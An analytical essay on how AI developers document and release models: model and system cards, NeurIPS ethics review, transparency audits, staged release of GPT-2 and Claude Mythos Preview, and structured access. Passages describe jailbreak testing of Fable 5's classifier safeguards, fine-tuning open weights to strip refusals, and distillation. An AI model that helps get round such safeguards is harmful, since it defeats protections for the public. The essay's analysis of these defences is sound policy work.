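Model cards suited models with one job, because a developer could list the intended uses and the affected groups. A general-purpose language model has too many of both to list. People also usually use it with instructions, filters and monitoring added by the company. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its account of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and again for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card, about 60 pages long, described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous answers out of the model and how OpenAI had changed it in response. Cards for leading models now usually cover whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, which Mitchell's nine sections did not mention.

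Some model cards also cover fine-tuning. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it reported in the card that it had fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, and that even this version did not reach OpenAI's own threshold for "High" risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI had asked outside reviewers to comment on the method, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to METR (2025), OpenAI stated in the card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and it told METR why it had not adopted the rest. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the recommendations METR considered most urgent. Readers can therefore compare the developer's account with a reviewer's, which is rarely possible.

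### Asking papers to report their social effects

While companies were working out what to put on cards, some researchers tried to have similar information included in scientific papers. In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers use their power over publication to make authors discuss harms as well as benefits. According to Shevlane, NeurIPS came to adopt the idea after people on Twitter attacked two papers accepted at its 2019 conference. One paper was on generating a person's face from a recording of their voice, and the other included a way to alter politicians' faces to look more left- or right-leaning. The organisers of the 2020 conference had to address the complaints.

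The 2020 conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, positive and negative, and allowed reviewers to refer papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Under the call for papers, which Ofer quoted on the forum LessWrong, the conference could reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. About 10% of authors in effect declined to write one, some by putting only "Not applicable". The organisers had allowed this for theoretical work, and authors took the exemption in a quarter of the papers on theory, against 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The other authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms. The longest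 statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

Ethics reviewers looked at only 13 papers, all otherwise likely to be accepted, and the conference rejected four of them. That is few compared with the nearly 2,000 papers it accepted, but it showed that the conference was prepared to reject papers after an ethics review.

Many authors disliked the statements. In a survey that Shevlane quotes, one respondent called them another burden on overworked researchers, and another said that anyone who liked writing fiction would be writing novels. Authors also wanted their papers accepted, and the people deciding would read any harms they admitted. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors had reason to play down harms and little reason to think hard about them, though some wrote thoughtful statements anyway.

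Shevlane's deeper criticism is that a single paper is usually the wrong unit for judging risk, because capabilities are spread over so many papers. Researchers published the training method known as backpropagation in 1986, but no one writing an impact statement then could have foreseen its effects, which depended on faster computers and many other techniques that came decades later. Reviewers who insist on specific effects can even lead researchers to remove larger concerns. A paper submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2022 warned that its work bore on artificial general intelligence, which might escape human control. After a reviewer asked for something more specific to the paper, the researchers replaced the warning with a statement that they could foresee no negative impact.

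This criticism applies less to papers that come with a capable model. Most NeurIPS papers contribute a method, which may be used in any application, but developers can test a trained model's abilities before releasing it. OpenAI had far more to write about than a researcher publishing a theorem, though it was still hard to predict what people would do with those abilities.

### Why NeurIPS weakened the requirement

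For 2021, new organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist for authors. One item was whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility.

In 2021, NeurIPS expanded its ethics review to 105 reviewers but changed its purpose. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described the review as "educational, not prohibitive". Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that their authors make changes, which they all did.

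The changes could be modest. Shevlane describes one of the eight, on a method for identifying chess players from their style of play. The paper's introduction implied that chess was a test case for identifying people from other behaviour, such as their writing. The organisers wanted the ethical issues discussed, so the revised paper included a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first. The conference accepted it with the method unchanged.

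A stricter regime would have needed reviewers to agree on which papers to stop, and they did not. In an experiment, the conference sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about one paper on both lists in every two such experiments, so the flags were not random, but whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on who read it. Reviewers also missed obvious cases, and late in the process Bengio and colleagues had to search the submissions by keyword to find papers on face and voice generation that nobody had flagged.

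The ethics review kept growing after that. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*, by Chen, Mackey and Poland, reports 396 ethics reviewers. But NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* made giving authors feedback their main job and reserved rejection for rare cases of gross violation.

In 2021, the chairs of NAACL, a conference on language processing, rejected one paper and accepted six after the authors met ethical conditions. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they concluded that a conference committee is "not the best group" to ensure ethical standards and that most of the review should happen before authors submit. By submission, researchers have finished the work and may already have put the paper and the model online.

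The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, took part in a workshop on these questions at NeurIPS 2020. In May 2021 it published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers and to treat discussion of harmful consequences as normal. It asked heads of laboratories to review those consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identified them. It asked conferences and journals to add possible consequences to their peer review criteria and to set up a separate process for papers that raised serious risks. Starting the review earlier addresses NAACL's complaint about timing, but it also returns most of the judgement to the laboratory that wants to publish, and outsiders can't check whether a laboratory followed the advice unless it publishes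 its review.

### How well do developers comply?

Hugging Face asks people who upload a model to add a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) reported in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, about 43%, had one. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but their cards were often thin. A keyword search found a section on training in about 74% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17% and one on evaluation in 15%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

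Developers evidently would rather describe how they made a model than where it fails. The number of sections on environmental impact may also overstate progress, since 542 of the 639 came from tools that write part of the card automatically. Gebru's group had hoped to avoid this kind of automation with datasheets.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose pages it left alone. Downloads rose moderately, which gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. Each card took only about 40 minutes, but that covers just writing down what somebody already knows. Testing a model on groups that its developer never considered takes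 much longer.

The results of more recent audits of Hugging Face vary widely with the models they include. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 models. It converted each model's page into a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the model's components and properties, and found that developers had supplied, on average, under 20% of the information that belongs in a model card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined only 100 cards, for models of different types and sizes. Over 90% described the model's design, test scores and computing needs, but only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable. The smaller sample probably contains fewer abandoned experiments, but even there, information about misuse and limits was missing more often than technical description.

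Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have examined the largest companies more closely in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of the training data to how people use the finished model. The researchers asked each company to submit a report, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know to judge whether a model can solve the problems or has memorised the answers.

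The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Both changes partly reflect how the index was compiled. Much of the rise came from facts that companies published for the first time in reports the organisers began requesting in 2024. In 2025 the organisers scored new companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to satisfy. The harder indicators applied to every company, yet Google lost only 6 points while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

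Companies that publish a model's weights do not always document the model well. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open models, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest, perhaps because corporate customers ask for documents before they sign contracts. Wan and colleagues do not expect the market to fix the most serious gaps.

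The index mostly measures disclosure, and a company can disclose that it tested very little. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined the testing itself in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND. They argue that most current tests are designed for hosted models and miss risks particular to open weights. They set out four criteria for suitable testing and applied them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

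### Late and missing cards

Even companies that normally publish long cards have released models without them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety results about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company regarded the first version as an experimental release and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own card because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

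OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since a weaker model than one already on the market may add little risk. Google's is harder to accept, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google itself chose the word "experimental". Each company decided for itself whether the norm applied, which is easy to do without an agreed definition of a release.

### Does documentation restrain anyone?

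Sceptics object that a company can describe a dangerous model in full and release it anyway. Cards may even make matters worse by making a commercial decision look careful. Evidence from conferences supports them. After NeurIPS made its ethics review educational, authors could satisfy most objections by adding a discussion, and the research went ahead.

Supporters reply that outsiders can use a card to hold a company to account. They can expose errors in the test results it publishes, and criticise it if it fails to produce a card it promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments with the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was honouring them. The two sides would have had little to argue about if companies had not already made a habit of publishing safety results.

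Documentation also gives lawmakers a starting point for disclosure rules. According to Wan's group, the 2023 index contributed to the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act. In its 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the US government encourage, standardise and, if appropriate, compel auditing and transparency. Legislators who want to require disclosure can copy a list of fields that companies already know how to fill in, and can see from the audits which fields companies leave blank.

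I think the supporters have the better of this argument for hosted models.

If a model card, even a late one, reveals a serious fault in a model the company hosts, critics can press the company to change or withdraw it. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so documentation can restrain the developer of an open-weight model only if someone outside the company reads it before the release and has the standing to object. METR had that role for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI still decided which recommendations to follow.

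## The case for releasing a model in stages

Supporters of staged release want to lengthen the period in which a developer can still change its plans, because outsiders can influence a release only during that time. The idea draws heavily on how security researchers handle software flaws, a practice OpenAI had in mind when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

### How security researchers disclose a flaw

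Publishing a security flaw in a popular program warns users but also shows attackers how to get in, while keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder waits a limited time before publishing.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how software flaws should be disclosed. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle reports of flaws.) The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software. The company checks the report and says when it expects to release a patch, a correction that users can install. The finder agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch in the meantime. Shortly before that day, the two sides exchange drafts of their announcements, and the company may give the patch early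 to customers whose own products depend on the software. Then both publish, and the flaw is listed in a public catalogue.

A company could delay a fix indefinitely, so the person who finds the flaw usually sets a deadline for publishing it. When CERT/CC handles a report itself, it plans to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the company, unless the parties negotiate another date. The industry's usual limit is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, according to a May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If the company stops answering, finders often publish anyway. The deadline makes the secrecy easier to accept, because everyone knows when it will end and the company has a reason to hurry. CERT/CC says the aim is to let defenders act without giving attackers a greater advantage.

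### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, the model wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news story, as law professor Rebecca Crootof recalled in an essay that October. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger ones, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

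OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, and pointed to the long debates over publication in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In computer security, the delay gives a company time to patch the flaw, but no company could issue a correction that would stop readers from believing false news. OpenAI set no date for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the name "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

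| 2019 | Weights in the newly public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (OpenAI first said 117 million) | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple detector for machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | Early results from outside researchers, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
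| November | 1.5 billion | Further results, a better detector and a model card |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human help this took, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also looked at how people were using the smallest version and at the demand for beneficial uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, so releasing it would add little risk. OpenAI admitted it was unsure about several of these factors and did not say how much weight it gave each one.

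Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers the larger versions. In August, it named four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model.

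Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But a person had picked some of the better samples to imitate how a propaganda team would work. The 72% is therefore a fair estimate for edited propaganda, but probably too high for spam that nobody reads before sending.

Detectors' accuracy was in the low to mid 90% range, but OpenAI thought they would need to reach at least 99.9% to be useful. If a website received a million posts a day, 1,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts would catch 950 of the machine posts but also wrongly flag 49,950 posts by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 999. Fine-tuning the model made its text harder to detect.

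OpenAI said in August that the findings on credibility made it more cautious about releasing language models, but in November it released the full model, giving several reasons. Readers in a further Cornell survey had rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. The full weights would also help researchers build detectors. And OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible, by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

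By then other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 protected the public less than it had in February. OpenAI said it kept to its staged release plan partly to give other developers a complete example of the process.

OpenAI's evidence on misuse was weak, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where the company could not see them. It could look for public discussion and obvious cases, but a careful spammer would have left neither, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The survey has a different problem, which is that small increases can add up over one company's releases, just as they can across many developers'. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter version, but 0.84 above the 355-million one. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change its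 plans, but it never said what score or how many cases would be enough.

### Publicity, secrecy and a bigger version of the same thing

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that many machine-learning researchers reacted critically in 2019, while people who worked on AI policy largely approved, even though this particular model did not seem especially risky.

In February 2019, Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to generate media hype. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Crootof (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that others suggested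 the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer is withholding a model out of caution or self-interest, as with Google's mammogram model. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. She suggests that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise reasons that aren't credible. OpenAI did some of this when it published samples, listed the misuses it feared and admitted it was not sure its decision was right. By November, the Cornell surveys had given some support to OpenAI's worry that people would believe the model's text, but there was no known misuse, which was closer to what the critics had expected.

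Researchers also complained that they could not check OpenAI's results without the weights. OpenAI responded by sharing the full model with partners and publishing a large set of its outputs for everyone else. This helped the researchers it had chosen far more than the rest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. A third party would probably find uses that the developer had not thought of. It would also help because researchers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

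Critics were right that GPT-2 was an incremental advance, and OpenAI had said much the same in its announcement. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the company's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the weights and data. The critics saw no reason to treat a bigger version of a familiar model as dangerous. But OpenAI reasoned that if size alone had improved the model this much, larger models would be better still, and developers would eventually need rules for publishing them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* similarly argued that research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people would misuse what they released. OpenAI was right about larger models, though this does not show that withholding GPT-2 prevented any harm.

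Several developers voluntarily followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of Grover, their text generator. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, because versions of Grover and GPT-2 of that size were already public. Connor Leahy had made his own copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

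### Why small models are poor warnings

Releasing the smallest version of a model first can't reveal many of the dangers of the largest, which weakens the case for doing so. OpenAI said in May that the 355-million-parameter version produced coherent text less easily than the full model. If nobody used the smaller version to write fake news, that might have been because it wrote badly, and people might still have used the full model for that purpose. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent.

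OpenAI could still learn from the small versions who was interested in the technology and what they wanted to do with it. The small versions also let researchers build detectors, although OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect. But most of what OpenAI learned about the full model came from people who had it, so giving it to a few partners was more informative about what it could do than publishing weaker versions.

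Two models can differ much more than the versions of GPT-2 did. In 2026 Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Watching how people misused Opus 4.6 would have given little idea of what they might do with Mythos.

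A weaker model is more useful for testing safeguards because a failure would matter less. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

### How "staged release" came to mean fewer users

The term now usually refers to a single model that a developer gradually opens to more people or with fewer restrictions. This changed as companies began to offer their best models as hosted services. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release broadly enough to cover both GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. The paper also estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

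Staging by access has two advantages over staging by size. Early users test the same model that everyone else will eventually get, so their findings apply to it directly. The developer can also return to an earlier stage as long as it keeps the weights secure, whereas OpenAI could not have withdrawn even the smallest GPT-2 after releasing it.

The newer meaning of "staged release" is also vaguer. A company might begin with fewer users, stricter filters or no fine-tuning, and call any of these a stage. It may also stage a release for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told subscribers that it was rolling the model out "in stages" because it could not predict demand and had limited computing capacity.

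### Claude Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety reasons, announcing that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

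Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave hosted access, with up to $100 million in free use, to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and thought some of them might not deploy those models safely. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then.

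This case fits the security practice more closely than GPT-2 did, because the flaws were in real software that somebody could patch. Anthropic reported the flaws in open-source software under its own disclosure policy, which follows the 90-day convention. For many flaws that were still unpatched, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The hashes partly address Crootof's pretext problem, because Anthropic can later prove what it knew in April without helping attackers now.

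By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning ones that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Patching was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. The company pointed out that most of the 90 days remained and that it was probably missing some patches, but acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

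Critics repeated some of the complaints about GPT-2. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. But the UK's AI Security Institute provided outside evidence of the model's abilities, reporting that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

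Schneier had a stronger point about patches. Almost five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public list. Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of the findings to maintainers, and the list marked 202 as fixed, although the company's own dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

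These numbers somewhat understate the project's usefulness. The total includes minor and unconfirmed findings, and it apparently covers only open-source projects, so it would leave out the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in its own browser. But the numbers do show that large companies benefit most from a head start, because they can assign staff to fix their code within days, while a volunteer has to fit the work around a job. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

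### What persuaded Anthropic to go further

In April, Anthropic had made a general release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, not on how many flaws defenders had patched. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public.

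Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, for example, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that outsiders offered rewards for breaking these safeguards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request. When one outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thought it probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage.

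The safeguards may well have improved enough in those weeks. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic had never said how many hours of failed attacks would be enough, or whether partial success by a government tester should delay the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a public version.

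Anthropic also decided who got early access. Organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Shortly before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. No neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021 made these choices, though Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

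The company kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for approved users. According to the security company Fluid Attacks, access to both models stopped for a time in June because of export controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By October even individual security researchers could apply for access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks them for government identification and an account of their work, and aims to decide within two days. Organisations that want to carry out authorised attacks need stronger proof of who they are and what they do. The early stages had become permanent levels of access, and most people will never reach the highest ones.

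### Thinking Machines' path to open weights

Anthropic has no plan to publish the weights of these models, so it can keep changing who may use them and for what. The American company Thinking Machines wants open weights to be a possible final stage of a staged release. In 2026, after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which proposes a series of steps for releasing more capable models.

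Defenders would get hosted access first, so that they could find and patch weaknesses, as in Project Glasswing. Approved defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's computers, for example to build better tools for finding flaws. Approved safety researchers could examine the model's internal workings. The public would get monitored access, so that the company could see how people misuse the model. The company might release the weights only after that. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage because it runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, but the stage is still useful because it lets users adapt the model while the provider keeps control of it.

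Thinking Machines would move to the next stage only when it had evidence about the model and about how ready defenders were. It would test which harmful tasks the model could complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happened once someone removed its safeguards. It would also ask whether organisations could, for instance, patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress. The order of the stages isn't fixed, and some models might never reach the last one. But the company also warns against moving too slowly, because defences built around an old model may be of little use against a new one.

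Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should make it pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. These are most of the questions a developer would need to answer to apply the scheme, and the company says it plans to publish a more detailed version. It also leaves the decision to the developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

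Monitored access has a weakness similar to that of small models. People who behave well while a company is watching may behave differently once they can run the model at home, and anyone planning a serious attack has a reason to wait for the weights. Thinking Machines tried to address part of this problem by testing versions of Inkling that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss-120b. These versions did no better on dangerous tasks than open-weight models already available for download. Four outside organisations that tested Inkling before its release also did not find that it added meaningful risk.

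That comparison was enough to justify publishing Inkling's weights. For a model more capable than anything already available, the comparison would show an increase in risk, and the developer would also have to decide how large an increase was acceptable.

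## The case for giving access to a model without handing it over

A developer can let millions of people use a model without giving any of them a copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this is usually the better way to release a model that could do harm. Under structured access, the developer limits what people can use the model for and stops them from altering or copying it. Shevlane thought the debate about publication norms should have focused on how to arrange access to the technology, rather than on which parts of a project a developer should publish.

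### A model is both information and a tool

A model's weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, like a paper or a dataset. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool that can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. People who follow publication norms treat a model as information, so a developer who worries about misuse looks for some of that information to withhold.

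Useful information can often be separated from private information. A sniffer dog lets the police find out whether a bag contains drugs without seeing what else is in it, and researchers can study the health of a population without reading any patient's records. A model's useful and harmful abilities usually can't be separated so neatly. A language model uses the same weights to write a marketing email and a fraudulent one, so the developer can't withhold only the part that writes fraudulent emails. Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" at which people know just enough to do only good things with a model, because they either know too little to run it or know enough to use it however they like.

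His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released in 2019. They had tried to remove offensive text from its training data, but found that it could still agree with unethical or biased statements. They therefore published the weights without the decoder, the code that uses the model's predictions to build a reply word by word. People who downloaded DialoGPT had to supply their own decoder before it could produce replies. *DialoGPT* (2019) states that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user".

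Users did not find this very hard. In January 2020 Microsoft added links to decoders written by other people, and in March it pointed out that anyone could talk to DialoGPT through Hugging Face with several lines of code. One of the listed decoders is ten lines long. Shevlane acknowledges that people who bothered to find a decoder may have been more responsible than average, but making people find one is a very imprecise way to control misuse. Microsoft offered its own decoder only to people it invited, but once other decoders appeared, trolls could get replies from DialoGPT as easily as careful researchers could.

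Even if a developer did find the right part to withhold, it could not take back the rest once released. This matters because a model's effects are hard to predict and may depend on tools that other people build later. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after realising that it had no right to sell them, but it could do so only because the Kindle's software allowed it. A developer has no such power over the computers of people who downloaded its model. Those people can also pass the model on, as happened after Meta gave the original LLaMA weights to approved applicants.

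Shevlane proposes that developers let people use a model without giving them the underlying information, such as its weights. He compares this to a keycard, which opens some of the rooms in a building and which the owner can cancel. His argument assumes that developers can't reliably remove dangerous abilities from the weights before publishing them. If they could, they would have much less reason to withhold the weights.

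### Controls on use and controls on copying

Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly give customers the DNA but keep the machine that makes it. They screen each order before filling it, because a customer might want the DNA for ordinary research or for a biological weapon.

Developers can build limits on use into a model or into the procedure for getting access to it. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical texts from the training data, but then the model would probably also be worse at translating a leaflet about asthma. With structured access, the developer could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. It could also monitor how people use the model, limit how many requests they send, or give some of them more access than others.

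These controls achieve little if people can modify or reproduce the model. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and someone with the training code and data can train a new version without them. The developer therefore has to keep the weights and training code on its own computers and protect them from theft.

Even without a copy of the model, a competitor can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service, it made this harder by limiting how much each customer could use the model. By default, it also showed only the five most likely next words, or parts of words, because a longer list would have been richer training data. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that only one of the company's largest customers could realistically have stolen the model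 this way.

Shevlane also considered whether developers could give people copies that they could use but not alter. One method encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. He called this approach "an uphill struggle", since the developer has to defend software running on somebody else's computer. It may still be necessary for a self-driving car, which has to keep working when it loses its internet connection.

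### GPT-3 and the decision about each use

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020 through a website and a programming interface. It had commercial reasons for keeping the weights, but it also worried that people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation. GPT-3 was well suited to hosting because it was too large for most people to run themselves. Users also often didn't need to fine-tune it, since they could describe a task in ordinary language or give a few examples. From December 2021, customers could also fine-tune it on OpenAI's computers.

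OpenAI decided whether to release each version of GPT-2, but releasing a version permitted every use of it. With GPT-3, OpenAI could decide about each use separately. Companies had to submit products built on GPT-3 for approval before launch. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged more sensitive cases individually.

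OpenAI was reluctant to approve a chatbot that would talk about anything, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. The company building the chatbot could precede every question with sample exchanges in which the chatbot answered questions about mathematics and declined one about politics. GPT-3 would then tend to continue the pattern. OpenAI could check that the company kept using the samples, which would have been impossible if the company had run GPT-3 itself.

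OpenAI also began to consider more kinds of risk. Its discussions of GPT-2 had focused on fake text, but its guidelines for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis, classifying people by protected characteristics, and extracting personal information from data. Shevlane suspects that developers pay more attention to a risk once they can do something about it. He admits that GPT-3's greater capability, or the extra time OpenAI had to think, could also explain the change.

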